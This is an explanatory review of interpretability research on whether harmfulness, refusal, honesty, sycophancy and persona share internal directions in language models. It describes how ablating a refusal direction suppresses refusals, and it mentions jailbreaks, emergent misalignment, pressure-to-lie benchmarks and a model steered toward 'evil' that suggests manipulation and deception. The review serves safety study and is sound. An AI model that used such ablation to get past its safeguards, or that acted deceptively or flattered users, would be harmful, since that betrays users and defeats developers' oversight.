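# Shared and separate internal representations of harmfulness, refusal, honesty and persona in language models

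## Safety dispositions and how researchers look for them inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text. Developers first train it on a huge body of text, after which it can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a model that continues a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Developers therefore fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, which adjusts its weights (the numbers the network has learned, also called parameters). After fine-tuning, it answers questions, refuses many harmful requests, mostly tells the truth, disagrees with the user at least sometimes, and keeps much the same character across conversations.

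Each of these stable tendencies is a disposition. Developers often want to change one disposition and need to know how that will affect the rest. A change to one should affect the others if they share structure inside the network, but it can leave them unchanged if each relies on separate structure.

*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) gives a reason to expect that training a model to flatter its users less would also improve its refusals of harmful requests. A user who asks for advice may be hoping for praise of a bad plan, and a user who asks for harmful help may add that a helpful assistant would trust them. In both cases pleasing the user conflicts with independent judgement, so a single tendency to please users could lead the model both to praise the bad plan and to comply with the harmful request.

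If there is a common cause of this kind, refusals should rise when flattery falls and drop when flattery rises, even for kinds of request that no refusal example covered. This makes the idea attractive, because any finite set of refusal examples leaves gaps. If the causes are separate, the refusal rate should stay roughly the same whichever way flattery moves, because spotting a dangerous request and resisting a compliment are different tasks. An intermediate possibility is that eagerness to please matters only when the user pressures the model with praise or disappointment. Wang and colleagues' own tests on three Qwen3.5 models came out closest to this.

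Fine-tuning sometimes changes a model's behaviour far more than intended. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Betley and colleagues used the term in the title of a 2025 paper, which Wang and colleagues cite alongside findings that even benign training examples can weaken refusal. Although such a result suggests a common cause, behaviour alone cannot establish one, because clumsy training can damage several unrelated things at once. Researchers therefore want to look inside the model, which first requires them to specify what they are looking for.

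### The dispositions

Judging a request harmful is different from refusing it. Here, "judging" means that the model's internal activity differs systematically between harmful and harmless requests. A model may refuse to explain how to "kill the lights" in a room, which is harmless (over-refusal), or comply with a dangerous request after a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past refusals). *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses these mistakes as test cases because, if a model refused every harmful request and no others, no measurement could distinguish judging a request harmful from refusing it.

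Models also refuse requests for reasons other than harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) includes refusals of requests that are too vague to answer, exceed the model's abilities, or assume that the model has a body.

A model's refusal to produce harmful content tells us little about its capability to do so. A model that declines to write a defamatory article may write a fluent one once something suppresses the refusal. For this reason, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) scores each reply twice. It identifies refusals by stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and uses a separate classifier, Llama Guard 2, to detect harmful content. Gibberish counts as neither a refusal nor harmful content.

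Truthfulness, in the internal sense, is the model's representation of whether a statement is true. Honesty is the disposition to assert what the model represents as true. Neither guarantees a correct answer, because a model that represents a false statement as true can honestly assert it. Usage of these terms varies. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, define honesty similarly but call a model truthful when it avoids asserting false statements, which is a property of its output.

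Most tests of honesty check only whether the answer is right, so they don't distinguish honesty from knowledge. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) try to separate the two by eliciting what the model takes to be true, then pressing it to lie and checking whether it contradicts itself. The benchmark's more than 1,500 examples include requests to invent statistics, continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, and stand by an earlier lie (*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, 2025). Among the models Ren and colleagues tested, the larger ones were more accurate but no more honest.

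Deference to the user, or sycophancy, has the least settled definition of these dispositions. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) attributes the popular definition to Sharma and colleagues, who describe a tendency to give answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. Other researchers include excessive praise and emotional validation, which may not involve a factual claim. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found five different ways of measuring sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which a response is sycophantic only if the user gave some cue, the response shifted to fit it, and the response became worse as a result. Without the last condition, a model that accepts a sound correction would count as sycophantic. These differences matter for the opening question because researchers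 can report "less sycophancy" in two experiments that changed different things.

Finally, a model plays a character, by default the assistant. A developer can install others by fine-tuning, and a user can ask for one in the prompt. Lambert prints replies to the question "Where can I buy steroids?" from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and from sarcastic, caring, casual, protective and poetic versions of it. All of them refuse. The original does so in one short sentence, while the sarcastic version first jokes about Arnold Schwarzenegger. This single prompt shows only that a model's manner can change while it still refuses. Characters can also carry values, though, and a model playing a villain would be expected to help with a crime. If the choice of character determines how a model treats harm, truth and flattery, then character is a candidate for the common cause.

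### Layers, positions and the residual stream

A language model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something and adds the result to the vector. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and its value at a particular layer an activation. For the token at position $t$ and layer $l$:

$$h_t^{(l)} = h_t^{(l-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}$$

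The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP term (a small feed-forward network) processes the result. Because layers only add vectors, a researcher can intervene by adding another one. These vectors contain 2,048 numbers per token in Qwen3.5-2B and 4,096 in Qwen3.5-9B.

Researchers have to choose which token's activations to read. Software wraps the user's message in a chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens marking where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn begins. Several template tokens therefore come between the last word of the request and the first word of the reply. Arditi and colleagues take their activations from these template tokens, while Zhao and colleagues compare the last token of the request with the last token of the template. The model has access to the whole request at both positions, but its activations may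 hold different information at each, so a direction found at one position may not match a direction found at the other.

### Concepts as directions

The idea that a concept corresponds to a direction is older than chat models. Word2vec, an early method for turning words into vectors, became famous for arithmetic in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". In 2023 Zou and colleagues applied the idea to the activations of large language models, calling their approach representation engineering, and reported directions for honesty and harmlessness among many others. *AdaptiveK* (2025) lists other concepts that researchers have found as directions, such as sentiment, political ideology, and space and time. The claim that important concepts generally take this form is still a hypothesis, but it has led to very simple tools.

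The simplest is the difference in means. A researcher runs the model on two contrasting sets of examples, averages the activations within each set, and subtracts:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

In a toy model whose activations have only two numbers, two harmful requests might give $(4, 7)$ and $(6, 5)$, with mean $(5, 6)$, and two harmless ones $(1, 3)$ and $(3, 1)$, with mean $(2, 2)$. Subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful mean gives $r = (3, 4)$. Its length is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, and dividing by that length gives the unit vector $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$ in the same direction.

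Arditi and colleagues computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at every layer and template position. They then kept the one candidate direction that best switched refusal off and on in a validation set while changing little else, so they chose their refusal direction partly for its effect. A difference in means also reflects whatever else differs between the two sets. Besides being harmful, the harmful requests differ from the harmless ones in topic, wording and whether the model refuses them. Persona vectors, the directions for character traits, come from the same subtraction between responses that show a trait and responses that do not.

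Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

$$x' = x + \alpha r$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the harmless activation $(1, 3)$ becomes $(4, 7)$, which matches the activation of one of the harmful requests. If the direction controls refusal, the model should now refuse a harmless request. A negative $\alpha$ moves the activation in the opposite direction. The size of $\alpha$ means little by itself. Even with unit-length directions, Joad and colleagues needed a strength of 100 in Gemma 2 9B and only 2.5 in Llama 3 8B.

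Ablation removes the direction instead. The dot product $x \cdot \hat r$ measures how far an activation extends along it, and subtracting that much leaves nothing along it:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$

For the harmful activation $(4, 7)$, the dot product is $4 \times 0.6 + 7 \times 0.8 = 8$. Subtracting $8 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (4.8, 6.4)$ leaves $(-0.8, 0.6)$. The harmless activation $(1, 3)$ has a dot product of 3 and also ends up at $(-0.8, 0.6)$, so the model can no longer distinguish the two requests. Losing one dimension is drastic here because there are only two, but a model with 4,096 numbers per token would still have 4,095.

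The example also shows a weakness of ablation. The harmless mean $(2, 2)$ has a component of 2.8 along $\hat r$, but ablation sets this component to 0 for every activation, so the result resembles neither a typical harmful request nor a typical harmless one. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) notes that ablation is not guaranteed to produce a meaningful activation, and reports one model whose output became nonsense. A drop in refusals after ablation is therefore informative only if the replies are still coherent.

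### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a classifier trained on a model's activations. It multiplies each number in the activation vector by a learned weight and uses the sum to predict, say, whether a statement is true. The weights also form a direction, but a probe can predict accurately from information that the model itself doesn't use. Zou and colleagues compared methods for finding a direction for utility (how good a situation is for someone) in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. A logistic regression probe read utility most accurately, yet strengthening or suppressing its direction hardly changed the model's behaviour.

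Researchers look for several kinds of evidence. A probe establishes a correlation. Steering tests whether the direction has a causal effect, and ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Restoring the direction after ablation tests whether it is enough to bring the behaviour back. A direction can pass one of these tests and fail another.

Difference in means requires the researcher to know in advance which contrast to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns features from the activations without a preset contrast. The autoencoder is a second, smaller network. Its encoder rewrites each activation as a much longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from the nonzero ones. For Qwen3.5-2B, Wang and colleagues use an autoencoder that rewrites 2,048 numbers as 32,768 features and keeps at most 50 of them per token. Each feature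 has its own direction in the residual stream, so a researcher can use it to steer the model. People still have to decide what a feature stands for. Wang and colleagues chose the feature whose average activity rose most from independent to sycophantic answers to the same questions.

### Comparing directions

Once there is a direction for flattery and another for refusal, the obvious thing to do is compare them. Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths:

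$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and $-1$ when they are opposite. The direction $(3, 4)$ has a cosine similarity of $24/25 = 0.96$ with $(4, 3)$ and of 0 with $(-4, 3)$. Adding $(4, 3)$ to an activation would also move it a long way along $(3, 4)$, whereas adding $(-4, 3)$ would not move it along $(3, 4)$ at all. However, this describes only a single layer, and adding either of two perpendicular directions may still lead to the same behaviour after later layers.

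Some dispositions may need more than one direction to represent them. A subspace is the set of all points that can be reached by combining a given set of directions. One direction spans a line, and two that are not parallel span a plane. Ablating a subspace means removing the component of each activation that lies within it. Arditi and colleagues write that a one-dimensional subspace mediates refusal, which means that a single direction is enough.

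## When similar directions indicate a shared mechanism

Suppose a researcher extracts a refusal direction and a flattery direction at the same layer and finds a cosine similarity of 0.6 between them. This could indicate that the two dispositions share a mechanism, so that changing one will change the other. Whether it does depends on what "share" means, and it could mean at least five things.

### Five senses of "shared"

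- The directions for the two dispositions point roughly the same way.
- A probe for one disposition also reads the other.
- Steering one disposition moves the other.
- Both dispositions depend on the same parameters, so removing those parameters impairs both.
- Training the model on one disposition changes the other.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three meanings of "linear representation": a concept can be a line in the vector space, something a linear probe can measure, or something an added vector can change. They prove that the three are closely linked, but only in the final layer and only for concepts expressed as a choice between two words, such as "king" and "queen". The proof doesn't cover refusal, because refusal isn't a choice between two words and researchers also look for its direction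 in earlier layers.

Without such conditions, none of the five senses guarantees the others. For example, two behaviours can share parameters without having similar directions, and training one doesn't always change the other. Suppose a small network's refusal has strength $a s x_1$ and its flattery has strength $b s x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are activations that vary independently and $a$, $b$ and $s$ are weights. The two directions are perpendicular, a probe for $x_1$ gives no information about $x_2$, and adding to $x_1$ doesn't change flattery. But halving $s$ halves both behaviours. Fine-tuning that strengthens refusal by raising $s$ also strengthens flattery, while fine-tuning that adjusts only $a$ does not.

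Separate mechanisms can also produce matching directions. For example, one part of a model might add a certain vector when the user seeks praise, while another part adds the same vector when the user asks for a role-play. Steering with the direction found for one behaviour would then also affect the other, but deleting either part would leave the other behaviour intact.

Reading and steering can give different results because a probe can rely on information that the model ignores. Such a probe will transfer between two dispositions whenever that information accompanies both in the data. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes a related point about image models, noting that a linear classifier may separate two classes even though no consistent direction turns one into the other. Conversely, if activations rarely vary along a vector, a probe has little to learn from it, but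 adding the vector may still change the output a great deal.

Training follows the gradient, the change in the weights that most quickly reduces the error on the training examples. This change may not involve the direction the researcher measured beforehand.

### Why a symmetric measure misses asymmetric effects

Cosine similarity is cheap to compute, so it matters how much it can predict about steering. Let activations have two numbers, and let two behaviours, A and B, have these directions:

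$$v_A = (1, 0), \qquad v_B = (0.6, 0.8)$$

Both have length 1, so their cosine similarity is their dot product, $1 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 0.8 = 0.6$. To find out what steering does, we also need to know how later layers turn an activation into behaviour. In this simple model each behaviour has a readout, a vector whose dot product with the activation gives the strength of the behaviour:

$$w_A = (1, 0), \qquad w_B = (-0.3, 1)$$

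If a behaviour has readout $w$, adding a direction $v$ changes it by $w \cdot v$. Steering with A therefore changes B by $-0.3 \times 1 + 1 \times 0 = -0.3$, and steering with B changes A by $1 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 0.8 = 0.6$.

| Direction added | Change in A | Change in B |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −0.3 |
| B | +0.6 | +0.62 |

Steering along direction A increases trait A, and steering along direction B increases trait B. But steering along A also decreases trait B, while steering along B increases trait A. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't predict these two cross-effects, which differ in size and even in sign.

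The cosine would correctly predict the cross-effects in both orders if each readout were the same vector as its direction. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes an ideal of this kind, in which perpendicular concept directions prevent unintended interference. In the example, $w_B$ is not a multiple of $v_B$, which is enough to make the prediction fail. Real models are more complicated because their later layers are nonlinear and the effective readout changes with the prompt and the steering strength. Researchers therefore have to measure the cross-effects by steering in both orders.

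### How large a cosine chance produces

In two dimensions a cosine of 0.6 is nothing unusual. In thousands of dimensions it would be extraordinary, because random directions there are nearly always close to perpendicular. The cosine of two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

For $d = 4096$, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of $1/64$, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero, so a random pair would reach it less than once in a billion tries.

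In a high-dimensional space, a cosine similarity of 0.1 between two directions can be statistically significant but may still matter very little. Even in the ideal case where readouts and directions coincide, adding one unit of one direction moves the other behaviour by only 0.1 units. The overlap accounts for 1% of the squared length of either vector.

Random directions are also a lenient baseline. Activations vary far more along some directions than others, and a difference in means tends to lie along those with the most variation. If a model's directions lay mostly within 100 of its 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation of their cosines would be 0.1, and the same cosine would be unremarkable. A fairer baseline is the typical cosine between directions for unrelated contrasts, extracted in the same way from the same layer.

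A cosine near zero is weak evidence of separate causes, since near-perpendicular is the default in high dimensions.

### Style and topic inside the difference in means

Incidental differences between the sets of examples can make two directions look alike. Suppose that refusal and flattery really have perpendicular directions, but that the harmful requests and the flattering replies both happen to be more emotional than the examples on the other side of each contrast. If emotional tone adds a third number $s$ to each direction, they become $(1, 0, s)$ and $(0, 1, s)$, with cosine similarity

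$$\frac{s^2}{1 + s^2}$$

With $s = 1$ the cosine is 0.5, entirely because of tone. If tone had entered the two contrasts with opposite signs, the cosine would be −0.5. Probes have the same problem. Park and colleagues give the example of a corpus where French text is disproportionately about men, so a probe for French would also learn something about gender.

Researchers can reduce confounds by balancing the examples. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared agreement with false claims against agreement with opinions, and controlled for factors including topic, the wording of the user's pushback, the number of turns and the length of the conversation. They still expect subtle differences to remain. Researchers can also build a direction for a suspected confound, remove it, and check whether the similarity remains,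 but this works only for confounds they have thought of.

### The choice of inner product

Cosine similarity also takes for granted that the ordinary dot product is the right way to measure angles between activations. Park and colleagues argue that training gives no reason to think so. At its last step, a language model gives the next word $y$ a probability that depends on the dot product of a context vector $\lambda(x)$ and a word vector $\gamma(y)$:

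$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y)\big)$$

Multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix $T$ and every context vector by $T^{-\top}$ (the inverse of $T$, transposed) can change the angles among word vectors, but it doesn't change the dot products between word and context vectors, or therefore the probabilities. The training loss depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, so it is the same for both sets of angles.

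The worked example behaves in the same way. Let

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \\ 0 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

and multiply the two directions by it. Direction A stays at $(1, 0)$ and direction B becomes $(0, 1)$. To keep behaviour the same, the readouts have to change by $T^{-\top}$, which turns them into $(1, 0.6)$ and $(-0.3, 0.62)$. Every entry in the table of effects is as before, yet the cosine has dropped from 0.6 to 0.

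Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a steering vector and a set of probe weights are different kinds of object because they transform differently when the coordinates change, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers. Taking the cosine between a probe and a steering vector therefore assumes a particular geometry.

Park and colleagues propose choosing the geometry by its meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other, as language (English or French) and gender (male or female) can, and they call an inner product causal if it makes all such pairs perpendicular. Assuming that separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary, they arrive at

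$$\langle u, v \rangle_C = u^\top \, \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} \, v$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. Its inverse gives less weight to directions along which words vary a lot anyway. In LLaMA-2 7B, most pairs among 27 concepts came out nearly perpendicular under this product, while related concepts, such as pairs of languages, formed visible clusters. In one test, steering from male to female raised "queen" relative to "king" without raising "King" relative to "king".

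This may not help much with dispositions. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that the method handles only binary concepts with single-token word pairs, and that one pair can stand for several concepts. Park and colleagues leave intermediate layers to future work. The method may also be circular here, because the product is meant to make separable concepts perpendicular, and whether refusal and flattery are separable is disputed. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) nevertheless uses the covariance-adjusted product as a test, treating near-zero values as a sign of approximate separability. But Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) report in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the perpendicularity Park and colleagues observed appears practically everywhere, including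 where it should not.

The ordinary cosine still has some merit, because a finished model has one fixed set of weights and its angles are facts about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this, but want evidence that the angles are stable across training runs before anyone attributes them to anything more general. They also find that the objection depends on where the researcher measures. Rescaling two sets of weights against each other inside an attention layer changes the angles there without changing what the model does, but it doesn't affect the residual stream. Most directions for dispositions are in the residual stream, so this version of the problem doesn't apply to their cosines.

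### Different vectors with the same effect

Even with the geometry settled, different vectors may have the same steering effects. If the activations in the worked example had a third number that neither readout used, steering with $(1, 0, 5)$ would have exactly the same effect as steering with $(1, 0, 0)$. We could then replace the two directions with $(1, 0, 5)$ and $(0.6, 0.8, 5)$, whose cosine is 0.98, or with $(1, 0, 5)$ and $(0.6, 0.8, -5)$, whose cosine is −0.94, without changing any of the steering effects.

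*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes this argument for real networks. For small steering strengths, the change in the model's output is approximately $\alpha J v$, where the Jacobian matrix $J$ measures how sensitive each output is to each number in the activation. If a vector $v_0$ satisfies $J v_0 = 0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect, and a researcher can't determine from behaviour alone which one the model uses.

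Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits, including truthfulness and agreeableness, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each trait they computed a difference in means and a first principal component, the direction of greatest variation in the activations. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the traits in the resulting text differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations in every case, and usually by less than the 0.2 they count as negligible.

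The algebra is correct, but the experiment is weaker evidence than it appears to be. Two vectors also have similar effects when neither has much effect, so the comparison is informative only where steering clearly changed the trait. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so in the case with a cosine of −0.54, the opposite vector, with a cosine of +0.54, was an equally valid choice. Two vectors are interchangeable only if $v_0$ has no effect on any prompt, but $J$ changes from prompt to prompt.

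Non-identifiability undermines the claim that a given vector is the model's representation of honesty, but researchers can still test directly whether adding the vector makes the model more honest. When comparing dispositions, a reasonable precaution is to extract each direction in several ways and check whether the directions remain similar.

### Pathways the model does not normally use

A vector may also change behaviour through a pathway the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed this for activation patching. In this method, a researcher runs the model on one prompt but replaces an activation, or its component along some direction, with the value from another prompt.

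An activation with only two numbers shows how this works. The first number is 1 for prompt P and −1 for prompt Q, but no later part of the model uses it. The second number controls the output but is 0 for both prompts. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant. Copying the whole activation from P into the run on Q changes $(-1, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$, which doesn't change the output.

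Now copy only the part along the diagonal $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two activations differ by $\sqrt{2}$ along it, so the patched activation is

$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

The patch changes the second number from 0 to 1, and this changes the output. It takes a difference between the prompts along a direction that has no effect and uses it to activate a direction that is normally inactive. The changed output therefore makes it look as if the diagonal carried the difference between the prompts, when it didn't.

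Makelov and colleagues found a case like this in a real model that had to choose which of two names completes a sentence. A direction in an MLP layer appeared to carry the position of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They think the same mechanism explains why researchers can alter a fact by editing weights in layers that don't seem to store it.

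They think patching can still work. In the same task they found a direction that held up under further tests, and they consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion than the inside of an MLP layer. A 2024 reply by Wu and colleagues disputes their interpretation. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give a more general explanation. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only when the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. In the example, patching along the other diagonal, $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, moves the second number to −1, and the two effects cancel.

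A simple check is therefore to copy the whole activation and see whether copying only the chosen part has a larger effect. On a sentiment task, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions with a method that rewards larger effects and patched them just before the output. Across six small models, these directions moved the answer 2 to 4.8 times as far as copying the whole activation did. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, so that it aimed to match the effect of copying the whole activation. A difference in means is safer in this respect because it involves no such training. But Arditi and colleagues selected their refusal direction partly by its effect, and strong steering with any vector can push activations well outside their normal range.

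### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists faced a similar problem when they tried to work out, from patients' behavior alone, whether two abilities depend on the same machinery. Their standard answer is the double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs the first ability but not the second, and another does the reverse. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the classic example of patients with damage to Broca's area, who have trouble producing speech, and patients with damage to Wernicke's area, who have trouble understanding it.

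One half of this pattern isn't enough to show that two abilities are separate. If damage impairs one ability and spares another, the impaired one may be harder, or the test of the spared one may be too crude to register a loss. Similarly, if a model refuses every request in a test set, steering could weaken its refusals considerably before the refusal rate changed. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* (Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues, 2026) compares a crude measure to a barometer that sometimes sticks. Such a measure can still support a double dissociation if it never moves in the wrong direction, but a single dissociation requires a measure that registers every change.

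*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a short proof. Suppose a single process $p$ determines both measures, and neither measure ever falls as $p$ increases. If the first measure is higher in condition 2 than in condition 1 and the second is lower, $p$ must have both increased and decreased. That is impossible, so no single process of this kind explains the results.

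The assumption that both measures rise with $p$ matters for language models because a single tendency to please the user could raise flattery and lower refusal, moving the two measures in opposite directions without a second process. Kadlec and van Rooij favour a stronger pattern, due to Dunn and Kirsner, called a reversed association, in which the two measures move together in one comparison and in opposite directions in another. If flattery went from 20% to 40% to 60% while refusal went from 50% to 70% to 55%, no single process could account for the results, whether it raised or lowered each rate.

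Evidence that rules out a single process is not enough to show that there are two separate parts. In *Double dissociation without modularity*, Plaut (1995) damaged an artificial word-reading network and obtained a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words, although the network had no separate component for either. Random damage to the same pathway could produce either deficit. Other modellers replied that fully distributed networks produce such results only through small-scale accidents. In *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, systematic damage to a simple electrical system that does have modules produced dissociations that need not, and typically would not, correspond to those modules.

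Researchers can choose which lesions to make in a language model, whereas neuropsychologists usually have to study the injuries their patients already have. This is a great advantage, but it also makes dissociations easier to manufacture. In the worked example, adding $(1, 0.3)$ raises A by 1 and leaves B unchanged, while adding $(0, 1)$ raises B by 1 and leaves A unchanged. Such a pair exists whenever the two readouts are not multiples of each other. A dissociation found by searching therefore shows that the behaviours can move separately, but not that they normally do. It is stronger evidence that they normally do if the directions come from ordinary examples of each disposition and were not tuned to dissociate.

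Baez and colleagues used directions of this kind for their two forms of sycophancy. In Gemma-3-12B-IT, the two steering vectors had a cosine of 0.84, and each steered the other form about as well as its own. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the cosine was −0.11. The Llama probes scored 0.91 and 0.92 on their own form, where 0.5 is chance, but the probe for false claims scored only 0.61 on opinions, and the probe for opinions scored 0.70 on false claims. Steering carried over weakly. Mismatched vectors shifted the sycophancy rates by 11 and 19 points, compared with 22 and 59 for matched ones. The Llama result is a partial double dissociation, since a strict one requires each intervention to leave the other behaviour intact.

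## How character traits and personas are arranged in activation space

Baez and colleagues compared two forms of a single trait. Other researchers have extracted directions for dozens of traits or hundreds of characters from the same model, which lets them look for a pattern across all the directions. Such a pattern would be evidence about whether character is the common cause of honesty, harmlessness and refusal.

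### How researchers extract a persona vector

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, and several later teams have reused their method. As Lambert describes it, a researcher only has to supply the name of a trait and a short description. The steps are as follows, with the settings from *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026):

1. A capable language model writes the test materials: five pairs of system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation), forty questions likely to bring out the trait, and a rubric for scoring it from 0 to 100. In each pair, one prompt encourages the trait and the other suppresses it.
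2. The model under study answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt. The researcher keeps the other half for testing the finished vector.
3. Another language model acts as a judge and scores how strongly the answers show the trait, which reveals whether the prompts worked.
4. The researcher averages the residual-stream activations over all the tokens of each answer, then takes the difference in means between the two groups of answers.
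5. The researcher compares layers and keeps the vector from the layer where steering works best.

The effect of steering depends heavily on the layer. Feng and colleagues tried five layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the same steering strength. Steering towards carelessness produced a score of 84.4 at layer 20, but only 15.6 at layer 15 and 17.5 at layer 25. If steering fails at one layer, that is therefore weak evidence that the trait has no direction.

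Arditi and colleagues computed their refusal direction from activations at tokens before the reply. A persona vector is instead computed from activations averaged over the reply, so the reply's tone and vocabulary can affect the vector. For example, a vector for "evil" could partly represent a melodramatic style.

Lambert gives the example of a model steered towards evil with a persona vector. At a steering strength of 0.5, its advice becomes slightly less ethical, at 1.5 it suggests manipulation and deception, and at 2.5 it produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm.

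Researchers can also use the vector to monitor a model without steering it. The projection of the last prompt token's activation onto the vector predicts how strongly the reply will show the trait, so a developer can flag a problem before the model writes anything. Researchers can use a similar measurement to find training examples likely to shift the model's character, and adding the vector during fine-tuning can prevent such shifts. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's personality from where its activations fall along persona vectors.

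### Whether traits add or interfere

The Big Five is a standard psychological model that describes personality along five dimensions: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Feng and colleagues extracted ten vectors from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one for each end of each dimension. They then steered the model with each vector and had GPT-4.1-mini score the trait in its replies. Four of the ten show how much the results varied:

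| Trait | Strength −1 | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The model was already so dependable that steering couldn't make it more so. Self-interest barely rose, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training. But developers presumably train against carelessness too, and carelessness rose from 2.8 to 96.2. Another possible explanation is that the model showed little self-interest even when the system prompt asked for it, so the two sets of answers hardly differed and the resulting vector was poor.

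*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 53 traits in two open-weight models. In one model, increasing the steering strength from 0 to 2.5 raised the score for hyperbole by 42 points and for impoliteness by 41, while the scores for respect and dependability fell slightly. Steering mostly brought out behavior that departed from the model's trained defaults. Steering can do little to increase refusals in a model that already refuses nearly every dangerous request, so researchers are more likely to see safety dispositions weaken together than strengthen together.

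Feng and colleagues call their ten vectors approximately orthogonal, or close to perpendicular. Vectors for opposite ends of a personality dimension point in nearly opposite directions (Lambert gives a cosine of −0.84 for outgoing and solitary), and most similarities between vectors from different dimensions are small. One exception is a positive similarity between nervous and careless. Feng and colleagues suggest this is because the training text often describes anxious people as inattentive.

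To test whether traits combine, researchers steered the model with sums and differences of vectors and gave it a personality questionnaire rewritten as scenarios, with each answer scored from 1 to 5. According to Lambert, adding the inventive and outgoing vectors raised extraversion by 1.13 points and openness by 0.20, both in the expected direction. Subtracting the solitary vector from the outgoing one also raised extraversion, but this is weak evidence that traits combine, because the two vectors are nearly opposite and subtracting one is much like adding the other again. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one was more informative, because it kept extraversion high while lowering agreeableness.

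In a more careful test, Feng and colleagues held outgoing steering at a strength of 1 and varied compassionate steering from −1 to 2. Extraversion changed by at most 1.2 points out of 100, while agreeableness rose by 5.0 to 5.7 points per unit of steering. This is good evidence that compassionate steering has little effect on extraversion, at least in this model. It doesn't show whether outgoing steering affects agreeableness, because steering effects can be asymmetric. The rise in agreeableness is also puzzlingly small, since moving from −1 to 0 with the compassionate vector alone had raised the score by 19 points. Outgoing steering may have weakened the effect, or the two sets of scores may not be comparable.

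Other studies find more overlap. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that its directions for the Big Five traits are neither orthogonal nor independent. For example, agreeableness and openness are correlated. Forcing all the directions to be orthogonal reduced the overlap but made steering much weaker.

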